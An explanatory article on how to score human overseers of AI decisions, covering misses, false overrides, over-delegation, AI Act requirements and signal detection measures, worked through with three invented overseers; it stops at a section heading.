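# Scoring how well people oversee AI decisions

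## What an oversight score is for

An oversight score measures how well a person checks an AI system's decisions. This person, the overseer, reviews each output and accepts it, overrules it or hands the case to someone else, such as a senior colleague. Overseers earn points for the cases they settle correctly. They lose points when they accept a wrong output (a miss), overrule a right one (a false override) or hand on too many cases they should have decided themselves. Some versions also account for workload, because an overseer who catches every error for an hour may be too tired to keep doing so for an eight-hour shift.

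### The overseer's job

A hospital might use an AI tool to check CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. A radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's reading, then accepts the reading or changes the report. If both miss a bleed, the patient goes untreated. If the tool flags a bleed that isn't there and the radiologist accepts it, the patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure. The radiologist can also cause harm by removing a correct finding.

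Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use this case to illustrate a general framework. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it, so a doctor's presence in the room is not enough. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

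Harm is hard to count directly because much of it shows up late, and a hospital would rather not wait for it. An oversight score therefore counts decisions instead. The number of misses and false overrides is a proxy for the likelihood of harm, and the points deducted for each can reflect how severe the harm would be.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the one before:

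- *Handover.* The human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The radiologist reads a scan that the tool cannot process, and needs to know enough about the situation to do so safely.
- *Error detection.* The human notices that an output is inadequate and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether this person can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.
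- *Synergy.* The human steps in on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Synergy, unlike error detection, takes the overseer's own mistakes into account. A radiologist who catches many of an AI tool's errors may still leave patients worse off by overriding its correct readings. A useful score therefore counts these false overrides as well as the errors caught. Establishing synergy also requires figures for how the AI and the person each perform alone.

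Oversight can also cover many cases at once. In the same hospital, a clinical safety officer may watch for drift in the tool's performance over weeks, and a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, where someone corrects one output before it does harm. A score for an individual overseer measures real-time oversight, so it would be a poor way to judge the safety officer, who may never overrule a reading.

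### Results and the conditions behind them

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions. The first is causal power, a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button doesn't give. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Severe sleep deprivation can undermine it, and so can a job as dull as watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The fourth is fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university admission system and deliberately overwrites high rankings for people of colour may meet the other three conditions, but the oversight is still ineffective.

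An oversight score measures results and leaves out the conditions people work under, which matters when someone gets a bad score. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser in such an office would leave wrong categories unchanged, just as a careless adviser would, and the two would get similar scores.

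Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together are what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If that is right, an adviser whose manager forbids overrides is not responsible for the errors that get through, whatever the score. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the job before the person. This also applies to intentions, which depend partly on what the employer wants. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts, staff processed notices without proper review under targets that favoured volume over accuracy.

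### Who wants a number

Designers want an oversight score because they have to choose between interfaces, and their intuitions about what helps an overseer are unreliable. For example, explaining a recommendation can lead to worse decisions, even though giving reasons would seem to make the recommendation easier to check. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine recommendations. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. To detect such an effect, a designer needs to score decisions made with both versions of the interface in the same way, not just check whether the interface has explanations.

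Employers can also use an oversight score to check whether training works. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter system errors in training become better at spotting them later on the real system. To find out whether a particular course had that effect, an employer needs to score people before and after it. Employers that use high-risk AI systems also have a legal reason to care. The EU's AI Act requires these "deployers" to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out.

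Some firms also have to prove to an outsider that their oversight works. Their evidence is often weak. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2026 that teams commonly point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. An outsider can see that a firm assigned someone and trained them, but a correct output doesn't show whether that person would have caught an error. (Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, so he has an interest in the problem being serious.) Assigning a qualified person isn't enough to show that oversight works. Bauer cites a crossover study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from MRI scans, in which 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance came from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

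### What the AI Act requires

Most of the demand for proof in Europe comes from Article 14 of the AI Act. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

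The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum rate of false overrides. Its only numerical requirement for overseers is that two people separately confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, and even that rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a single pass mark for all high-risk systems is unlikely.

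As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation (Annex I). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Lawmakers did not change the wording of Article 14. One reason they gave for amending the Act was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

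### Checklists and tests

Without such standards, it is unclear how an auditor would decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from a checklist to an experiment.

An auditor makes a checklist by turning the legal text into items to tick, such as whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to over-trust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and firms know the format from other kinds of audit. But an auditor can tick every item for an overseer who never catches an error. The list also has no natural end, because one could always add more detailed items on the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

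An empirical test puts overseers in front of the system for a set time and records whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The results can be used to compute a score, but the test is expensive because someone with training in psychology or human-computer interaction has to plan it and interpret the results. Those results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test when the AI or the staff changes. In one large study of hiring and lending decisions, summarised by the EDPS, researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals and also held interviews and workshops. They found that participants were no more inclined to follow the recommendations of a fair system than those of an unfair one, which a checklist would be unlikely to reveal.

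Langer and colleagues favour combining checklists and tests, for instance by starting with a checklist and using a test where the checklist gives no clear result. They worry that if neither method matures, there will be no testable standard. Almost any arrangement could then count as compliant, and a firm could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, already offers a combination of sorts, though its disclaimer rules out use as a formal compliance assessment. Many of its items concern paperwork and job design. Others require an organisation to run tests, either by planting anomalies in the stream of cases and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, or by checking periodically how operators decide without the system. These periodic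 checks would supply the human-alone figure needed for any claim of synergy. The checklist suggests performance indicators that include the "error detection rate" and the "override frequency", but it gives no method for combining them.

### Two easy measures that fail

An organisation in a hurry will be tempted to skip all this and use a figure it already has. The most obvious one is accuracy, the share of cases that end with the right decision.

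Suppose the CT tool is right on 90 scans out of 100, and each reading is a yes or no, so overruling a wrong reading produces the right one. A radiologist who approves all 100 readings without opening an image catches no errors but still has 90 correct reports, an accuracy of 90%. A colleague who catches eight of the ten wrong readings but also overrules nine of the 90 right ones has 8 + 81 = 89 correct reports, one fewer than the first radiologist.

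Accuracy is misleading here because most of it comes from the AI. If the vendor releases a version that is right 99 times in 100, the radiologist who never looks rises to 99%. Accuracy does show whether the human and the tool together beat the tool alone, provided that all errors are equally serious. In this example, the two together do slightly worse (89 against 90). But errors are rarely equally serious. If the eight catches were bleeds that the tool had missed, and the nine false overrides only meant a second look at healthy patients, most hospitals would much rather have the colleague.

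The override rate is the share of outputs that the overseer overrules. It identifies somewho approves everything, because their rate is zero, but it doesn't measure whether the overruled outputs were wrong. Suppose an AI tool gets ten of 100 readings wrong, and two radiologists each overrule ten. One overrules the ten wrong readings and finishes with 100 correct reports. The other overrules ten right readings, accepts all ten wrong ones and finishes with 80 correct reports, when the tool alone would have produced 90. Both have an override rate of 10%, which looks ideal on a dashboard because it matches the tool's error rate.

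Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. It may fall because the AI has improved, because the overseer has stopped paying attention, or because a manager has discouraged overrides, as in the Polish offices. Override counts can help judge the *system*. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. Judging the overseer requires knowing which overrides were right, which means having a correct answer for every case that counts towards the score. For a haemorrhage, a follow-up scan or a panel of specialists can often supply one. This is much harder for the fairness of a hiring decision because, as Langer and colleagues point out, there are several definitions of fairness and no decision can satisfy them all.

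## Deciding what counts as a correct call, an error or over-delegation

Once every case has a known right answer, a scorer can sort the cases by whether the AI was right and what the overseer did with its output.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrules | Overseer delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is wrong** | Miss | Correct call | Correct call, if there was good reason to hand the case on |
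| **AI is right** | Correct call | False override | Possible over-delegation |

The first two columns are straightforward for yes-or-no cases. With more than two possible answers, a doctor might reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. That should count as a misclassification, even though the doctor was right to intervene.

Delegated cases are harder to score because the overseer gives no answer to compare with the truth. An overseer could get a perfect score by delegating everything if every delegated case counted as correct. But counting them all as errors gives overseers a reason to guess on cases they aren't equipped to judge.

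### Three invented overseers

An invented example shows why that column matters. Ana, Ben and Chloe each check the same 200 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 180 right and 20 wrong. Ana accepts every output. Ben decides every case himself, catching 14 of the 20 wrong outputs but overruling 12 right ones. Chloe escalates 60 cases to a senior reviewer and decides the other 140.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
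|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted (misses) | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs escalated | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Right outputs accepted | 180 | 168 | 134 |
| Right outputs overruled (false overrides) | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Right outputs escalated | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| **Correct** | **180** | **182** | **152** |
| **Misclassified** | **20** | **18** | **4** |
| **Needlessly escalated** | **0** | **0** | **44** |

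The totals count escalating a wrong output as correct and escalating a right one as needless. By this rule, Ben makes only two more correct calls than Ana, who did no checking. Chloe has the fewest correct calls but also the fewest misclassifications. If the senior reviewer decides all 60 escalated cases correctly, 196 of Chloe's 200 cases end with the correct decision, far more than for Ana or Ben. But the organisation pays for 60 extra reviews, and in 44 of them the AI's output was already right.

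### Delegating to a person and delegating to the AI

Chloe hands cases to another person, but an overseer can also hand a case to the AI by accepting its answer without forming their own view. Ana may have done this 200 times. The outcome table can't show whether she did, because its "accepts" column includes both outputs accepted after a careful check and outputs accepted unread.

People do treat these as different choices. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, an AI's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants chose what they would do on a similar task in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to use the AI and check its work 59% of the time, to reject its help 29% of the time and to delegate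 fully 12% of the time. They chose to check even in 37 of the 64 trials where they gave the AI the highest trust rating. But participants were only saying what they would do, and people may check less when they have real work to get through.

Needless escalation takes up a senior reviewer's time and delays the case, while delegating to the AI saves time but lets its errors through. When an overseer sees each output, the score already counts those errors as misses, so a separate penalty for delegating to the AI would count them twice. In this kind of work, "over-delegation" is therefore best reserved for needless escalation.

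In workflows where people can hand a case to the AI before seeing its answer, the decision to score is instead whether they hand it over. In machine learning, "deferral" often means that the AI passes a case to a person, so a high deferral rate reflects the system's design more than anyone's judgment. Two organisations could each report a "delegation rate" of 30% and mean opposite things, so organisations have to state who hands cases to whom when they publish a score.

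### Three definitions of over-delegation

The simplest definition sets a maximum share of cases that an overseer may pass on, and counts anything above it as over-delegation. For example, under England's *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, a service should refer fewer than 9% of women for further assessment after a first screen, and fewer than 4% after later ones, to avoid unnecessary tests. Machine-learning researchers use similar limits to represent scarce human time. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset, limits the fraction of each batch of cases that an AI may defer to people, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still overwhelm a team on a particular day.

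This definition needs only the number of cases and the number handed on, so nobody has to know the right answers. Chloe escalates 30% of her cases, so a 10% limit would put her 40 cases over. But the limit doesn't show which 40 she should have kept, and she could comply by keeping the cases she understands least. Breast screening may carry a similar risk. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* reports a study in which a lower rate of recall for further testing was associated with more cancers appearing between screenings. The researchers suggested setting a minimum recall rate as well.

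Under the second definition, an overseer over-delegates by handing on a case they would have decided correctly. Optometrists' referrals to hospital eye services are an example. *Assessment of optometrists' referral accuracy and contributing factors* (Carmichael, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 studies of these referrals. It describes a referral as a "false positive" if the optometrist could safely have managed the patient in primary care. Optometrists who had been registered longer made fewer false positives, which suggests that inexperience leads to caution.

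Measured accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a good referral. In one reviewed study of 569 referrals, 94% were justified if the hospital only had to avoid discharging the patient with normal vision, but only 76% were if it had to confirm the optometrist's diagnosis. Some studies also excluded hospital decisions that relied on equipment optometrists don't usually have. That seems fair, since the question is what the optometrist could have decided with the tools available. As Carmichael and colleagues point out, referring a patient when unsure may be in the patient's best interests.

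To apply this definition, a scorer needs the right answer and the answer the overseer would have given. Most workflows never record the overseer's answer, but they could by asking for a provisional one before each escalation. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, 30 optometrists reviewed 30 cases, some with AI suggestions, and chose a diagnosis, a referral option and a confidence rating for each. The study therefore recorded a diagnosis even when the optometrist referred the patient.

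On a yes-or-no case, an overseer with no idea of the answer still guesses right half the time. If Chloe escalated 20 cases that baffled her, about ten of her provisional answers would be right, and she would be penalised for those escalations even though they were sensible. Confidence ratings partly fix this if an escalation counts as needless only when the provisional answer was both right and confident. But overseers who know this rule can avoid the penalty by always claiming to be unsure.

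**Handing a case to someone who does no better.** This definition compares the two people's answers. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, make the comparison for AI models that pass cases to humans, and the same arithmetic works for an overseer and a senior reviewer. Score each person's answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the original decider's score from the receiver's:

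*effect of handing on = receiver's score − original decider's score*

The result of delegating a case is +1 if the receiver corrects the overseer's error, 0 if both are right or both are wrong, and −1 if the receiver changes a right answer to a wrong one. A case is over-delegated if the result is 0 or −1, which includes every delegated case that the overseer would have decided correctly and every one that both people get wrong. Delegating a case that both get wrong doesn't reduce accuracy, but it wastes the receiver's time.

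Chloe's example shows why the receiver matters. Her total of 152 includes full credit for the 16 errors she escalated, whatever happens to them next. If the senior reviewer caught only 70% of wrong outputs, as Ben does, about five of those errors would survive the extra review.

This definition needs the most data: the right answer, the overseer's provisional answer and the receiver's answer. Palomba and colleagues also give a method for when the cases handed on have the receiver's answer but not the overseer's. It requires a system that hands on every case above a cut-off, such as a certain level of estimated difficulty. Cases just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so a jump in accuracy there shows the effect of handing on. The estimate holds only near the cut-off, and the method can't be used for a person who hands cases on by hunch.

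| Over-delegation means... | Data needed |
|---|---|
| exceeding an allowed share | Number of cases, number handed on, a limit |
| handing on a case one would have decided rightly | Right answers, overseer's provisional answers |
| handing a case to someone who does no better | Right answers, provisional answers, receiver's answers |

The fairest way to judge an individual overseer is usually by whether they would have decided correctly themselves, because overseers don't choose how good their senior colleagues are. Comparing the overseer's answer with the senior colleague's is better for judging whether the escalation system is worthwhile. A limit on the share of cases escalated is useful mainly for protecting senior reviewers' time.

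The rule that counts 44 of Chloe's escalations as needless is a shortcut for when nobody has recorded provisional answers. It uses only the right answers and the AI's outputs, and assumes that the overseer should have accepted every output that was right. This scores Chloe too harshly if some of the 44 cases were difficult, and too leniently if she could easily have caught some of the 16 errors herself.

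### How badly people delegate

There is good evidence that people choose the wrong cases to delegate. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues asked 449 online workers in 2018 to classify 100 images of animals and everyday objects, with ten options for each. Some worked alone. Others could delegate any image to an AI after seeing the image but without seeing the AI's answer. They knew the AI's overall accuracy and earned five cents for each correct answer, whether they or the AI gave it.

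| Who decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

The option to delegate to the AI gave people no statistically significant advantage, and they would have done better by handing over every image. Delegation worked far better when the AI delegated to people. The researchers simulated this by pairing the AI with people who had classified all 100 images, and using the person's answer whenever the AI's estimate of its own chance of being right fell below average human accuracy. This produced 87% accuracy, close to the 89.9% possible if each image had gone to whichever of the two would get it right.

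In a second experiment, with 453 people, the researchers tested whether participants lacked a good strategy. Without advice, participants delegated 13% of images. Those advised to delegate whenever they weren't fully certain delegated 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, which could have been chance. When the software delegated every uncertain image automatically, accuracy reached 77.5%, still not a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone.

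So people were willing to delegate, but they didn't know which images they would get wrong. Their certainty tracked difficulty on easier images but had almost no relationship to it on images that fewer than 70% of people could classify. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability *metaknowledge*, knowing what you know. In a later experiment, telling people the right answer after every image didn't noticeably change how much they delegated. Self-rated certainty was still somewhat informative. In the group that chose for itself which images to delegate, people were right on 87% of the images they kept and felt sure about, but on only 43% of those they kept at the lowest level of certainty.

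These results are a problem for any score that relies on an allowed share. The average participant would have stayed within a 20% limit on delegation, yet they delegated too few images, and the wrong ones. The experiment is an imperfect guide to oversight, because its participants had no special training and delegated to a machine whose answer they couldn't see, whereas an overseer starts with the AI's answer.

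### Delegating unseen and adopting advice

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both situations with the same people. They ran 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On buzzer questions, an AI could answer for the team without permission, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. The team could only control an AI by muting it for the rest of the game, and had to decide whether to do so before hearing the next question. On bonus questions, the players agreed on their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave a final answer.

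The paper counts 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt advice. But according to the appendix, 387 is the number of buzzer responses logged along with whether the AI was muted, and players muted an AI about 150 times.

Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and teams captured 79% of the gain available to a player with perfect foresight. But they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of mutings came too late, which counts as over-delegation in the terms used above. Perfect foresight is a harsh standard, though. A player who had it would mute an unreliable AI just before its first costly mistake, while a sensible team has to see some mistakes first, so late muting partly reflects good judgment. Early mutings were less frequent but are harder to excuse. They came almost ten questions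 too soon on average in games of 20.

The same players did much better when they could see the AI's answer. In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.7% of the cases where it would have helped, and were misled by the AI in 1.5%. The main exception was when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer while the other suggested the correct one. In those cases, teams failed to adopt the correct suggestion 60.7% of the time.

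The error rates for muting and for advice aren't directly comparable, since the first concerns timing over a whole game and the second single answers. They still show that a person's record of delegating without seeing the AI's output is a poor substitute for a test of how they handle outputs they can inspect. Most oversight work resembles the bonus questions, except that overseers rarely have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

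Better information can improve delegation, but people don't make full use of it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to delegate. When they received new evidence about its accuracy, they changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 240 people predicted incomes and could delegate to an AI. Showing them both how incomes varied between groups and where the AI was accurate significantly improved results, but showing them only one of these did not. An overseer who escalates badly may therefore lack information about the cases, the AI or both.

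### Over-delegation as a rational choice

Even someone who knows exactly how good they and the AI are may delegate too much, if delegation saves them effort and someone else bears most of the cost of errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of this. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. If checking reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. The chance of success after delegating is then

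*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*w

where *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of being right, *p*w is the worker's, and *φ* (phi) is the chance that the worker notices an AI error. More careful checking raises *φ* but takes more effort.

In the paper's main illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker would have to notice about 38% of the AI's errors just to match the accuracy of working by hand. Now take a worker who can't spot any of them, and for whom doing the task by hand costs 2 units of effort. A success rather than a failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. If the worker delegates without checking:

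- The worker loses 1.4 units from the lower success rate (14 × 0.10) but saves 2 units of effort, for a net gain of 0.6.
- The institution loses 2.6 units (26 × 0.10) and saves only 0.6, for a net loss of 2.

The worker delegates and the institution is worse off, even though nobody has misjudged the AI. The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. In this example, the worker does everything by hand if the effort required is below 1.4 units and delegates everything if it is above. A better AI can make things worse. If its accuracy rises to 70%, the threshold falls to 0.7 units, so more workers delegate without checking even though they would still be more accurate by hand. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which some over-delegation arises whenever doing the task personally takes the worker any effort.

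Both models concern delegation to an AI, but the same logic plausibly applies to escalation. Passing a hard case to a senior reviewer saves Chloe effort, and using the reviewer's time has no downside for her unless it lowers her score.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit their model to real data from a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI help. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, but took about a third less time per case with the AI. This is consistent with giving up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers don't present the exercise as a test of the model.

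## Measuring error detection and reliance separately

Ben made only two more correct decisions than Ana, even though he caught 14 errors and she checked nothing. A single total doesn't show how differently they worked, so it makes sense to measure the parts of an overseer's performance before combining them.

The most important parts of oversight performance are how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they intervene at all. Either can cause a poor result, and the remedies differ. Someone who can't see the errors needs training or better information about each case, while someone who sees them but rarely acts may need clearer instructions or a manager who stops discouraging overrides. Measuring the two parts first also postpones any dispute over how to weight them in a composite score. People may later revise the weights, but the underlying measurements stay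 the same.

Research on AI-assisted decisions often doesn't separate error detection from reliance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies tend to measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether an interface has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

Psychologists separate the two parts with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to oversight. They argue that oversight is effective only if people detect errors reliably, and that the theory helps explain what makes people better or worse at detecting them.

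### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

The calculation starts by counting flags. An overseer flags an output by overruling it or escalating it, since either shows some doubt about it. Two rates follow:

*hit rate (H) = wrong outputs flagged ÷ all wrong outputs*

*false-alarm rate (F) = right outputs flagged ÷ all right outputs*

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, out of 20 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
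| Right outputs flagged, out of 180 | 0 | 12 | 46 |
| **Hit rate (H)** | **0** | **0.70** | **0.90** |
| **False-alarm rate (F)** | **0** | **0.067** | **0.256** |

Unlike accuracy, neither rate automatically improves when the AI does, because each has its own denominator.

The two rates are only meaningful together, because an overseer can reach a hit rate of 1 by flagging everything or a false-alarm rate of 0 by flagging nothing. Chloe has more hits than Ben but also more false alarms, so it isn't obvious from the table whether she is better at spotting errors or just flags more.

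### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some right ones. In the simplest version, the levels of suspicion for right outputs form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and those for wrong outputs form a second curve of the same width, centred higher on the scale. The overseer flags any output that looks more suspicious than some threshold.

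Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Its unit is the standard deviation, a measure of a curve's width (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but the two rates show where the threshold must lie. The calculation uses a function called z, which converts the share of a bell curve below some point into that point's distance from the centre. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Most spreadsheets have it, usually as NORM.S.INV. For Ben, the steps are:

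1. He flags 6.7% of right outputs, so 6.7% of their curve lies above his threshold. Since z(0.067) is −1.50, the threshold is 1.50 standard deviations above the centre of that curve.
2. He flags 70% of wrong outputs. Since z(0.70) is 0.52, the threshold is 0.52 standard deviations below the centre of the other curve.
3. The distance between the centres is the sum of the two, about 2.0.

Written as a formula, this is

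*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. Ben's midpoint is about 1.01 standard deviations above the centre for right outputs and his threshold is at 1.50, so his c is about 0.5. In general,

*c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2*

A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to intervene, and a negative c means they intervene readily. When c is zero, the share of wrong outputs they miss equals the share of right outputs they flag.

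| | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −1.50 | −0.66 |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | **about 2.0** | **about 1.9** |
| **Criterion (c)** | **about 0.5** | **about −0.3** |

Ben and Chloe are about equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but they differ in how readily they intervene. If Ben kept his sensitivity but adopted Chloe's criterion, the model predicts that he would flag about 18 of the 20 wrong outputs and about 44 of the 180 right ones, close to Chloe's actual 18 and 46. A course on spotting errors would therefore do little to close the gap between them, but an instruction to flag more cases might. Whether Ben should flag more depends on how heavily a miss is weighted against a needless flag.

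*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two measures for language models that check the work of other AI systems. It considers whether an elaborate record of the steps behind an answer might make errors harder for the checker to see, which would lower d′, or give the checker more to doubt, which would lower c. An accuracy figure can't distinguish between these two effects, although a designer would respond to them in opposite ways.

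There are two reasons for caution about comparing Ben and Chloe. First, 16 of Chloe's 18 hits are escalations, which show that she had doubts but not that she knew the right answer. Second, the cases she decided herself included only four wrong outputs, two of which she overruled, and four is too few to support an estimate.

The other is the assumption that both curves have the same width. If wrong outputs vary more than correct ones in how suspicious they look, d′ will change when an overseer only moves the threshold, which makes it harder to compare a cautious person with a bold one. One pair of rates per person isn't enough to test the assumption. Asking overseers how confident they are in each decision helps, because each level of confidence then works as a separate threshold.

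### Detecting unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Applying the theory to inaccurate outputs is straightforward, since a scan either shows a bleed or doesn't. They point out that applying it to unfair outputs requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. Without that standard, no one can say which flags are hits and which are false alarms.

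Some standards can't be applied to a single case. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30 out of 100 men and 20 out of 100 equally qualified women. If fairness means equal shortlisting rates, the tool is unfair. But a recruiter who reviews one case at a time can't detect this from a woman's rejection, because the tool also rejected 70 men. Even someone with all the figures couldn't say which of the 80 rejected women should have been shortlisted, because the unfairness is in the difference between the two rates.

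Other standards do apply to single cases, such as whether the tool would have reached the same result if the applicant had been a man. A tester can check this by submitting each application twice, changing only the gender, and then calculate H and F for a recruiter who reviews the results. But the recruiter normally sees just one version and has to guess what the tool would have done with the other, so a low d′ on this task may reflect missing information more than a lack of skill.

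The choice of standard also affects the score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether an overseer at a company that uses a hiring tool is bound by the fairness standard of the company that built it. If the two companies have different standards, the same override could count as a hit under one and a false alarm under the other. It is therefore best to calculate separate figures for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and to state which fairness standard was used.

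### Overseers who never flag anything

The formulas break down for Ana. Both her rates are zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so her d′ is undefined. The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of cases the rate is based on, and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n. In effect, it credits Ana with half a flag among the wrong outputs and half a flag among the right ones:

- Her hit rate becomes 0.5/20 = 0.025, and z(0.025) is −1.96.
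- Her false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/180 = 0.0028, and z(0.0028) is −2.77.
- Her d′ is then −1.96 + 2.77, or about 0.8, and her c is about 2.4.

The value of c is reasonable, since it corresponds to someone who almost never intervenes. But the value of d′ is wrong, because it suggests that Ana has some ability to spot errors, when she treated every output the same.

This happens because half a flag among 20 cases is a higher rate than half a flag among 180. If 100 of the 200 outputs were wrong, the corrected rates would be equal and her d′ would be 0. If only ten were wrong, it would be 1.1. An overseer who flagged all 200 cases would get a d′ of −0.8, which would make them seem worse than guessing. Another common correction, which adds a half to every count of flags and one to every total, also gives Ana a d′ of about 0.8.

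In oversight work, wrong outputs are usually much rarer than right ones, and a score especially needs to identify people who approve everything. It is safest to report that Ana flagged nothing and leave her d′ blank. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is another option. It needs no correction and gives Ana 0, Ben 0.63 and Chloe 0.64, but it doesn't separate sensitivity from criterion as signal detection theory does. A test with equal numbers of wrong and right outputs avoids the artefact. More wrong outputs would also reduce the sampling error in everyone else's figures. With 20, one extra catch would raise Ben's d′ from 2.0 to 2.2.

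### An experiment with automated advice

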